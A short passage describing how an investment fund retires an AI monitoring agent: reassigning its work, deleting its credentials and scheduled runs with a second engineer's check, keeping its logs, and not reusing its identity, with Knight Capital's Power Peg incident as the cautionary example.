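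When the fund retires an agent, it first assigns the monitoring to a person or another approved agent. The engineers then delete the old agent's credentials, rules, scheduled runs and connections, and a second engineer checks every machine that held them. Open cases stay with their reviewers. The fund keeps the mandate, prompts and logs because it may discover a missed problem a year later and need to know what the agent had read. It never gives the old agent's identity to a new one, because a forgotten rule could then take effect again, as when Knight's reused switch reactivated Power Peg.
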